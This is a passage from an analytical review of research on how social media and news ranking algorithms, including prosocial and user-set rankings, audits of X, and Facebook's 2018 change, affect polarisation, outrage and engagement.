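Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four.

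The researchers ran two experiments at the same time, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in total. In one, the extension moved hostile posts down the feeds of a random half of the participants. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched participants' own political side to the feeds of a random half. Everyone used an unaltered feed for three days, and the changes then lasted a week. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed and in a longer survey the day after the experiment. Each figure below is a comparison with the relevant control group.

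| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth the day after (95% interval) | Warmth, surveyed in the feed | Anger, surveyed in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | +3.2 | −5.1 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) | −2.6 | +5.1 |

Both intervals for the day after nearly reach zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. The two together are more convincing because separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version published in Science in November 2025, found no detectable difference between the parties. The changes in anger did not last until the final survey.

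Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these effects to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison does not show how long the effects last, since the final survey came one day after the experiment ended. The participants were also unusually exposed to politics, because the researchers excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened.

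The result appears to contradict Meta's 2020 experiments, which found no effect on affective polarisation. Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* quotes two outside experts who disagree about this. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, thinks the result directly challenges Meta's findings. Walter Quattrociocchi thinks it helps reconcile the evidence, because changing a feed's ideological balance often does little, while changing how much animosity it contains has a measurable effect.

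Quattrociocchi's reading fits the numbers better. Before the experiment, participants on X saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Cutting the hostile posts by 91% removed about 15 a day, whereas the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources probably removed about three political posts a day, hostile or not. The Facebook experiment could also have missed an effect as small as the one on X. If a standard deviation is again 30 degrees, the 2.1-degree effect on X is 0.07 s.d., below the Facebook experiment's limit of 0.12 s.d.

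Experiments on video recommendations also suggest that changing their political slant does little in the short run. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and gave some people slanted recommendations and others balanced ones. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they found limited effects on political attitudes. An imitation site offers more control than a live feed, but people may behave differently there than they do at home.

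In the X experiment, adding 23% more hostile posts changed people's feelings about as much as removing 91% of the hostile posts, and it is unclear why. The added posts all came from the participant's own side, while the demoted ones came from both, so hostility from allies may have more influence than hostility from opponents. The uncertainty intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could be quite different in size.

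The evidence on engagement is less clear. In the 2024 version, people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of what they saw, compared with 5.0% in the control group, and people shown more hostile posts liked 5.5%, compared with 4.5%. Neither these differences nor those in time spent were statistically significant. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an account of the Science version, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Showing people fewer hostile posts therefore seems likely to reduce engagement slightly.

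Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, engagement ranking may increase hostility in feeds mainly by promoting political posts as a whole.

### Five rankings over six months

A one-week experiment on one platform cannot show whether such effects last. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three of the rankings from a design competition they held and added two of their own. The sample was 9,386 Americans who kept the extension for at least a week, including 2,729 in a control group.

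Most of the designs are forms of bridging-based ranking, which favours content valued by people on opposing sides, or content with constructive qualities.

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as reasoning, curiosity, respect and compassion.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same, and also moved down posts and comments with insults, threats, scapegoating or moral outrage.
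- Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that an LLM expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that broke political stereotypes, such as a conservative supporting abortion rights.
- Add News inserted posts from reliable news outlets.

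The second ranking shows how the target changes. Classifiers give each post a score from 0 to 1 for each quality, and the ranking combines the averages:

score = constructive qualities − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

With invented scores for the same two posts about the council's road charge, the clear summary averages 0.3 for constructive qualities and zero for the rest, so it scores 0.30. The jibe averages 0.1 for constructive qualities, 0.5 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity, so it scores −0.35. Under the engagement weights, the jibe scored much higher than the summary. The new formula leaves out how likely the reader is to reply, but the extension can only score posts the platform has already selected.

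Under Diverse Approval, the LLM rates each post from 1 to 5 on behalf of each party, and only the lower rating counts. A post that scores 5 with Republicans and 2 with Democrats fails, while one that scores 3 with both passes, even though its average is lower.

These scores are also proxies. Stray and colleagues had to drop their classifier for nuance because it mostly detected long comments. They also did not systematically check the LLM's ratings for Diverse Approval against human judgements. If a platform used such a score for everyone, authors could learn to write posts that score well, as they now write posts that get clicks.

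The table compares each ranking with the control group. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level. The experience index combines answers to four questions about the previous two weeks, including whether people had learned something useful or had seen content they considered bad for the world.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation (s.d.) | Experience index (s.d.) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day |
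|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.003 to 0.051. That would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile for polarisation. The gap in warmth between the parties, which averaged about 40 degrees, narrowed by 1.5 degrees, although that result on its own was not quite statistically significant.

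Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. But the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other. About half of the fall in the polarisation index came from people cooling towards their own party. If the same share applies to the gap, participants warmed to the other party by only about 0.7 degrees.

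The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings did nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The polarisation result is more credible than that suggests because all five estimates are in the same direction and agree with the experiment on X. The study does not show which ranking is best, since the differences between the five are small compared with the margins of error.

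General trust in other people also rose, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, so modest effects on these outcomes remain possible. Dropout rates were similar in the treatment and control groups.

### Time spent and reported experience

Stray and colleagues report that the five rankings together reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X. They conclude that a platform does not always have to choose between its business and the public good.

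Those combined figures almost certainly describe only two of the rankings. They match the separate results for the two Uprank Bridging designs to within about 0.001 minutes, even though the other three designs had different effects. This seems to be because the statistical model compares people on the same date who are the same number of days into treatment, and only the Uprank Bridging groups started at the same time as the control group. A simple average of all five rankings gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

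The broader conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because two of the rankings significantly increased time on X. But Diverse Approval reduced it by half a minute, so the effect depends on the ranking's design. These figures cover only desktop use and don't measure advertising revenue.

Companies have run many private tests of this kind, and *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) summarises what people in the industry learned from them. Ranking by engagement keeps users coming back, and companies can often retain more users by adding signals of quality or predictions of how a user would answer a survey question about a post. Such changes can alter how often people report particular experiences, but they seldom shift broad attitudes such as polarisation enough for an ordinary test to detect.

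The prosocial rankings worsened reported experience. The index fell by 0.038 s.d. overall, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both filled part of the feed with posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and may have shown them unwelcome news or opinions. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking reduced polarisation without detectably worsening reported experience.

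### Adding news to the feed

Add News is the design closest to what an editor would add to a feed. Its designers used 95 outlets that both NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, two companies that rate news sources, listed as highly reliable. They drew 25% of the posts from left-leaning outlets, 50% from moderate ones and 25% from right-leaning ones.

The software then matched this news to each person's interests. It took a random sample of 50 posts from the person's recent feed and found the five news posts most similar to each. A news post earned a point each time it appeared in one of these groups. If eight of a resident's 50 sampled posts were about traffic, a report on the road charge could earn up to eight points from them. The 50 news posts with the most points joined a queue. The system removed nothing from the feed, and inserted posts could make up at most 15% of what a person saw in a day.

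Affective polarisation fell by 0.044 s.d. in this group, the largest of the five estimates. News knowledge, which the designers had hoped to improve, did not rise. In each survey, participants read five recent political headlines, some of which the researchers had altered, and judged whether each was true. The estimate for Add News was −0.089 s.d., with a 95% interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.04, so the experiment rules out all but a very small gain on this test.

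The test may have missed some of what people learned. It covered top national stories, while the software picked news that resembled what each person already saw. Someone could have learned a lot about the road charge and still got a question about Congress wrong. People may also have scrolled past the extra posts, or already known the main stories from elsewhere.

Stray and colleagues found that, across all five rankings, knowledge fell by 0.147 standard deviations among people who were not Democrats and did not change detectably among Democrats. This would be a serious side effect if real, but it is one of two dozen subgroup comparisons, so it needs a separate test before anyone relies on it.

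In an earlier experiment, Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, randomly offered American Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative outlets, which they could choose to accept. News from the opposing side reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 s.d., or just under one degree, but did not detectably change people's political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found the opposite on X, where opinions changed but affective polarisation did not.

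Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, even when they subscribed to both, so following an opposing outlet had less effect than it could have. Add News avoided this problem by inserting posts directly, which also required no effort from the reader. It used a balanced set of outlets, which suggests that news does not have to come from the opposing side to reduce hostility. Balance may still matter, because other studies have linked news that suits a reader's existing views to higher polarisation.

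### Who chooses the target

A ranking designed to reduce hostility between parties is a form of political influence. It changes how voters feel about politicians and their supporters, and a platform could apply it to millions of people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The classifiers also embody judgements about political speech. Residents who think the council ignored them may have good reason to write angrily and blame it. But a ranking that penalises moral outrage and scapegoating would probably place their posts below those of councillors who defend the charge in measured language, regardless of who is right.

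Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce consensus. Piccardi and colleagues took their eight features from earlier research that treats them as threats to democracy whichever party they come from, and found no detectable difference in effects by party. Chenyan Jia, a member of that team, told Northeastern University that, because of "censorship concerns", they did not remove any posts.

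The point about removal is the weakest of these, because moving hostile posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91%, which for most readers is close to removal. Similar effects on Democrats and Republicans are better evidence of fairness, but they do not show whether the ranking favours people in power over people with grievances.

A stronger reply is that the existing feed is not neutral. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that engagement ranking already favours some values, such as novelty and enjoyment, over others. If so, leaving the ranking alone is also a choice with political effects. This answers the claim that only the new rankings interfere, but it does not give researchers or companies the authority to choose the replacement.

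The case for intervening also depends on what it achieves. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarisation leads people to support political violence or undemocratic behaviour. Their rankings reduced polarisation slightly but did not detectably reduce support for partisan violence. A platform would therefore be asking its users to accept political influence for a small improvement in how they feel about one another, and any further benefits are still unproven.

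### Letting users set the weights

Users could choose for themselves what the ranking rewards. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers and platforms had usually picked a single value to promote without asking users. Their browser extension lets X users give more or less weight to 78 values, drawn from six existing lists. In an experiment with 257 people, those offered all 78 values could express what they wanted more precisely than those offered only one of the lists.

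Jahanbakhsh and colleagues use a shorter list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and equality. An LLM rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1:

score = Σ (user's weight for the value × strength of the value in the post)

The formula has the same structure as X's, but it uses values instead of predicted actions, and the user sets the weights. If a user sets caring to 1 and power to −1, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for power gets a total of 3.

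The researchers first checked whether people noticed the difference. They showed 141 participants pairs of feeds built from their own X posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the participant held strongly. Participants picked the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They always recognised a feed ranked by concern for nature, but did no better than chance with one ranked by avoiding upsetting others.

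In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders. They found the resulting feeds harder to recognise as they adjusted more values, although the effect levelled off. The order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's ranking. The average correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.06, which means that the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time.

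These experiments show that people can steer a feed in a direction they recognise, but not that they would be happier with it after a month or better informed. Personal control cannot guarantee the social benefits that prosocial rankings aim for, because someone who enjoys hostile political arguments could ask for more of them.

Platforms have begun to offer simpler controls. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could describe what they want to see in their own words, which an LLM then interprets. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, notes that Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, and asks what happens when the two conflict. Suppose a user asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches one to the end. If the system treats this as new evidence of interest, it may gradually override the request. In Kleinberg and colleagues'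 model, the user's impulsive self would be overruling the reflective self that wrote the instruction.

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, argues that an explicit request to pause or remove a topic should hold for a stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Outsiders could test whether a platform honours such requests by excluding a topic and recording whether it comes back early. The platform could still adjust how it applies a softer request to "show less", provided it explained what that request meant.

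Even reliable controls would reach only some users, and the company would still decide what the feed rewards for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use the controls platforms already provide, though the choices of those who do tend to agree with other measures of quality. Plain-language controls may attract more people than menus of settings, but Trattner accepts that controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open them.

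## Audits and usage records of deployed feeds

Few people change a feed's settings, so most of what users see depends on the company's default ranking. Researchers can record the ranking's output in an audit, and occasionally a company shares logs of what users saw and clicked. These records come from feeds in everyday use, but researchers can learn little from them about how feeds affect belief, because users are usually not randomly assigned to different feeds.

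### What an audit compares

An audit of a social media feed usually compares the ranked feed with the chronological one for the same person at the same moment. Suppose 10 of the latest 100 posts from accounts that a resident follows are jibes about the road charge, while the ranked feed has 15 jibes in 100 posts. The ranking has amplified jibes by 50%:

amplification = (share of ranked feed ÷ share of baseline) − 1

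Each participant supplies both a ranked feed and a comparison feed, so differences in whom people follow cancel out, and a few hundred volunteers can be enough. An audit can't compare opinions the same way, because each participant has only one set of them and the audit includes no similar people who spent the past year without the ranked feed. It can therefore show that ranking amplifies some content, but not that it changes what people believe.

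An audit can also understate amplification, because past ranking has influenced the chronological feed used as the baseline. People follow accounts that the algorithm showed them, and authors may write what it promotes. Suppose jibes make up 10% of the resident's chronological feed and 15% of the ranked one, but would have made up only 5% of the chronological feed without years of ranking. Ranking has then tripled their share, but the audit measures only the rise from 10% to 15%.

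*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of X, describes how earlier researchers collected feeds. Some used sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate typical users but may be shown different content from real people. Others studied a random 1% of users whose timelines Twitter had kept chronological, and found that the ranking amplified political content, especially from right-wing sources. Because Twitter chose this group at random, comparing its members' beliefs with other users' would have tested whether the ranking affects belief, but the published comparison covered only exposure.

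Audits of X have reached different conclusions about how its ranking affects news quality. Sock-puppet audits found that the ranking slightly favoured low-quality news sources, whereas *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, which recruited real users, found that the ranked feed had less news than the chronological one but of higher quality. Differences in method or changes to the algorithm between audits could explain this. The findings on quantity are more consistent. The sock-puppet accounts received fewer outside links in the ranked feed, and Gauthier and colleagues found that news outlets' share of the ranked feed was less than half their share of the chronological one.

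### Posts that Twitter users said they did not want

Twitter's internal A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also wanted the posts it showed them, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed, along with the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these posts in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the post made them feel about each side.

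The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 s.d. They made people feel worse about the other side (−0.17 s.d.) and slightly better about their own (0.08 s.d.). Readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, since platforms test whether users come back. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the posts' content, so the readers' biases probably don't explain it.

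These results support the idea that what people do differs from what they say they want, but mainly for political posts. Across all posts, people slightly preferred the ones the algorithm had picked.

The figure of −0.17 s.d. measures a reaction to a single post, so it is not evidence of lasting polarisation. Someone might feel worse about the other party after each of several posts and be back to normal by the evening. Its units are based on how much reactions vary from post to post, so it also cannot be compared with the 0.12 s.d. shift in opinions that Gauthier and colleagues found after seven weeks. Participants also had to rate posts they might normally have scrolled past. They were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey, and 56% of them were Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey.

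The researchers then re-sorted each person's 20 or so posts by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This analysis was exploratory, and nobody was given a new feed to use. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the selected posts expressed more happiness, less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between the parties.

Almost all of that improvement came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. For a resident who opposes the road charge, a ranking like this would drop posts that mock drivers and keep posts that mock councillors. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the alternative ranking also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

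Many posts had tied scores, because people could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". When the researchers broke these ties in favour of less hostile posts instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and readers saw no more posts from their own side. A platform could therefore follow stated preferences and use a second criterion where users have no strong view. It would also have far more than 20 posts to choose from, including civil ones from the other side that users might welcome.

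Stated preferences do not always favour the reader's own group. In research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, cited by Milli and colleagues, engagement ranking increased people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly by deliberate choice, in which case asking them to reflect would not remove the bias.

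### Users' values and what X amplifies

If people engage with political posts they would rather not see, some kinds of engagement may be less reliable for ranking posts than others. Epstein and colleagues looked for the less reliable kinds in an audit published in August 2026. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, matched to national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds, and participants filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 basic values.

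A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how each value affected the chance that a post from an account a person followed would reach the ranked feed. X amplified posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for nature. The comparison excluded posts from accounts the person did not follow, which X also adds to the "For You" feed.

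Finally, the researchers correlated each person's ranking of the 19 values with the values in their feed and with those in the posts they engaged with. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly, and a correlation of −1 would mean they were opposite.

| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
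| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

For all users together, the correlation between how they ranked values and what X amplified was weak and negative (−0.15). If a user ranks one value above another, X amplifies the preferred value more about 45% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For posts by followed accounts, the figure is about 60%. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

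People can also be satisfied with a feed that doesn't match their values. A person can rank caring above tradition and still want to read about a royal funeral. Milli and colleagues' question about individual posts better measures what people want from a feed, and its results were less negative for posts in general.

### Whether replies cause the mismatch

Users liked and reposted content that fitted their values, so those actions would not obviously lead X to amplify content that conflicted with those values. Replies are the exception. Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats reply to posts that offend them, and that X's model learns to predict these replies and therefore shows Democrats more such posts.

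Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like. If the model's predictions matched the recorded behaviour, replies would have contributed one to two times as much to ranking scores as likes and reposts combined, depending on the ratio of likes to reposts. Replies could therefore have had a large influence on the ranking despite being rare, if X was still using similar weights in late 2024.

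The data on replies are the weak point. The records of personal engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies, split between Democrats and Republicans. The audit also did not observe the algorithm learning from anyone's replies. Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test the mechanism causally and with much more data.

*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary by Stanford HAI, which partly funded the work, overstates the results by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper found the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement it recorded.

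The partisan gap could have other causes. Epstein told 404 Media that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with. The audit gives the first explanation some support, because the posts with the most engagement across the platform mostly expressed values that Republicans hold. If X's model learns partly from what is popular across all users, Democrats could get more of these posts without replying to any.

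The gap might exist even if the algorithm treats both parties the same. As the paper describes it, the calculation compares every user's values with one amplification figure per value. If those figures are the same for all users, a ranking that promotes tradition and security will match Republicans' values better than Democrats', because Republicans tend to rank those values higher. The result would then be good evidence that X's average ranking fits Democrats worse, but weak evidence for 404 Media's description of an algorithm that learns what each user hates. Researchers could test that description by following individual users over time and checking whether those who reply to an offensive post are then shown more like it.

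Nor can the audit separate predicted engagement from the other rules in X's code, although engagement signals predominate, according to Jahanbakhsh and colleagues.

### X's response

X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post on 18 August 2026 that the ranking no longer favoured replies in the way the study described. According to Bier, X had known that angry replies led people to see more ragebait, and the model's reply predictions had contributed most. In July, X gave those predictions what Bier called a "15x boost" for posts by friends, which supposedly cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

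Bier's admission may be better evidence for the reply mechanism than the audit's 65 or so replies, because X can see activity across the whole platform. The claimed improvement is harder to assess because X has not published the measurements behind it. Bonk still saw plenty of ragebait, though one journalist's feed is weak evidence. The description also does not quite match the code X released that month, which added 15 points to the usual 5 for a reply to a mutual follower, making it count four times as much.

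A boost for friends would make quarrels with strangers and public figures rank lower, but it would not discourage quarrels between friends, as the earlier example of the two acquaintances' posts showed. The 2024 audit covered only posts by accounts the user followed. If Bier is right, a repeat of it should find that X now boosts posts that clash with the user's values much less when their authors do not follow the user back.

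### Negative news in a personalised app

News app software chooses among publishers' stories instead of other users' posts. In *Negativity Biases Online*, Noh and Soroka analysed six months of records from about 25,000 users of SmartNews, an app with roughly 10 million American users in 2022. The records include every story that appeared in a person's feed and whether the person opened it. Most data on reading habits include only what people clicked, so researchers cannot tell whether people read bad news because they prefer it or because their feeds are full of it.

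This information distinguishes the two. For example, suppose a reader opens 20% of the negative stories in the feed and 10% of the others.

| Case | Negative share of feed | Negative share of stories opened |
|---|---|---|
| No preference for negative stories | 40% | 40% |
| Reader's own preference, same feed | 40% | 57% |
| Reader's own preference, feed adapted to it | 50% | 67% |

The reader's own preference adds 17 percentage points to the negative share of what they read, and personalisation adds another 10. Someone with only the click records would see that 67% of what the reader clicked on was negative, but could not tell how much of that was due to the app.

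Noh and Soroka found lasting differences in how strongly people favoured negative stories, and the same differences in the feeds SmartNews personalised for them. Personalisation therefore seems to reproduce a reader's existing bias in what the app offers next. This need not push everyone towards bad news, since a reader who avoids negative stories could get a more cheerful feed than average.

The stability of these differences matters for the theory that recommenders change people's tastes. Noh and Soroka argue that if a preference for bad news is mostly a fixed trait, the feed may satisfy it without changing it much. The feed has more scope to alter reading habits if the preference varies with circumstances. Their results suggest that at least a substantial part of the preference is fixed. But SmartNews did not randomly assign people to personalised and ordinary feeds, so personalisation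 may have helped to keep the differences in place. A reader who follows crime or war will also open many negative stories because of their subject rather than their tone.

### Facebook's 2018 change

Audits and usage logs record which of the available stories software selects, but testing Clementson's argument about supply requires evidence of what authors produce, ideally from before and after a change in ranking. Facebook changed its ranking in January 2018 to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the aim was to bring people closer together and improve their well-being.

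The Wall Street Journal described the effects of Facebook's new formula in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), based on internal company documents. The formula gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how closely the people involved were connected. As on X, a post that started a long argument could score far higher than one that people simply liked.

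Facebook's own researchers concluded that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and attributed this to the new algorithm. Parties elsewhere in Europe told Facebook that they too felt pressure to attack their opponents. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that a divisive list about white people had done extremely well under the new ranking, and that BuzzFeed's staff felt they had to make bad content or lose their audience.

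These accounts are valuable because the people who adapted explained their reasons in private and at the time. They are still only moderate evidence that adaptation happened, and weak evidence of its size. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output. Parties and publishers also had reasons to blame Facebook for choices that attracted criticism, and Polish campaigns might have turned negative anyway in 2019, when the country held both European and national elections. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. That is a fair objection to blaming the ranking for polarisation in general, but it does not explain why a party would say it had changed its posts because of the algorithm.

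### Whether authors learn from engagement

Studies of Twitter have measured adaptation more systematically, though they don't compare behaviour before and after a change in ranking. The incentive to adapt is well documented. An analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress found that negative partisan attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements (Petrova, 2026, *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*).

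Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2023), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, looked at whether politicians respond to that incentive. They classified 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and found that incivility rose by 23% over a decade from 2009. Politicians whose uncivil tweets got more likes and retweets later posted more uncivil tweets. Ramaswamy and Bailey's study of candidates would have missed such a change because it examined their choice of subject, not their tone.

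It is less clear that ranking was responsible. Twitter did not make a ranked timeline the default until 2016, so for most of that decade politicians were learning from followers who read tweets in chronological order. Likes can reward incivility without an algorithm, although ranking may strengthen the reward by showing popular posts to more people. American politics also became more hostile over the same years, which could have increased both the incivility and the likes it received.

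In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. When a user's outrage earned twice the usual likes and shares, the user expressed about 2–3% more outrage the next day. Participants also learned to express more outrage when it was rewarded in experiments where the researchers controlled the feedback, which is evidence that the rewards caused the change.

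Brady and colleagues measured a response of 2–3%, much weaker than the full copying assumed in the earlier example of the supply effect, where a 10% advantage in reach raised jibes from 10% of all posts to 43% in 20 rounds. At the measured rate, with one round a day, jibes would still make up only about 10.5% of posts after 20 days. If the daily effects accumulated without fading, that share would reach 19–25% after a year. The study does not show whether they accumulate, so its results are consistent with either a negligible or a large supply effect.

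Evidence about news outlets is weaker. Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* reports that emotionally charged negative posts also grew among politically balanced outlets. A researcher on the project attributes this growth to the pursuit of engagement, but the trend has no comparison group, so some of the growth may reflect worse events.

Researchers could still get better evidence on the effects of Facebook's 2018 ranking change by comparing what parties and publishers posted on Facebook with what they posted on Twitter. Many used both platforms at the time, and only Facebook's ranking changed that January. If their Facebook posts became more negative while their tweets about the same events did not, the new ranking would be the most likely cause. If both changed equally, elections or the news would be a better explanation.

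## Evidence from inside news organisations on placement, timing, personalisation and subscriptions

Newspapers control their own homepages, alerts and paywalls, but not how Facebook ranks their stories. Many also know whether readers who clicked on their stories later subscribed, so researchers can compare engagement and subscriptions as commercial targets at the same publisher.

### Choosing a story's place on the homepage

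One of the best-documented placement systems is Sophi, which the Globe and Mail, a Canadian national newspaper, built for its website. By 2021 the software chose 99% of the articles on the site, according to Digiday. Sophi updated every page every ten minutes, according to the newspaper's own account, published by the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA). It scored each article by how much it helped to keep subscribers, win new ones, earn advertising revenue and persuade readers to register.

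The score also had to allow for where a story had already appeared. A story at the top of the page gets more clicks than the same story lower down, and software that ignored this would keep promoting whatever it had promoted before. The Globe did not publish Sophi's formula, but a simple one that fits the description is:

predicted return = average clicks in the slot × story's appeal relative to the average story × value of each click

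Suppose an average story on the local newspaper's site gets 1,000 clicks in the top slot and 100 in the fifteenth. The road charge story gets 900 clicks in the top slot, and a story about a celebrity's holiday gets 200 in the fifteenth. That is twice the average for that slot, so the celebrity story would probably get 2,000 clicks at the top. But if each click on it earns 1p, and each click on the road charge story earns 4p because some of those readers subscribe, the top slot would earn £20 with the celebrity story and £36 with the road charge story. Software would swap the two stories if it maximised clicks, but not if it maximised revenue.

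Editors at the Globe kept control of the top three stories on the homepage and the business page. They limited how many articles Sophi could take from each section (up to four on politics, for example) and could overrule any of its choices. The Online News Association's *Sophi Automation*, the Globe's entry for a journalism award, adds that editors set a maximum age for articles and trained the software to recognise unsuitable ones. Before handing over the homepage, they compared their version with Sophi's every ten minutes.

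The New York Times publishes over 250 stories a day but has room for only 50 to 60 on its homepage. By October 2024, algorithms were helping to fill nearly half of that space, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), written by the newspaper's data scientists. Editors choose which stories are eligible, and a bandit algorithm like those used in headline tests ranks them by expected engagement, sometimes combined with a score for editorial importance. Editors can also pin a story to the top or guarantee every story a minimum number of views before the algorithm takes over. Higher minimums tend to reduce overall engagement, so the newspaper uses A/B tests to decide how much engagement to give up.

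An importance score is useful only if it captures what editors would have chosen. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) suggests that editors' choices are difficult to learn from past homepages. Given two articles from the same newspaper homepage, a model correctly predicted which one the editors had placed higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

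### What is known about Sophi's results

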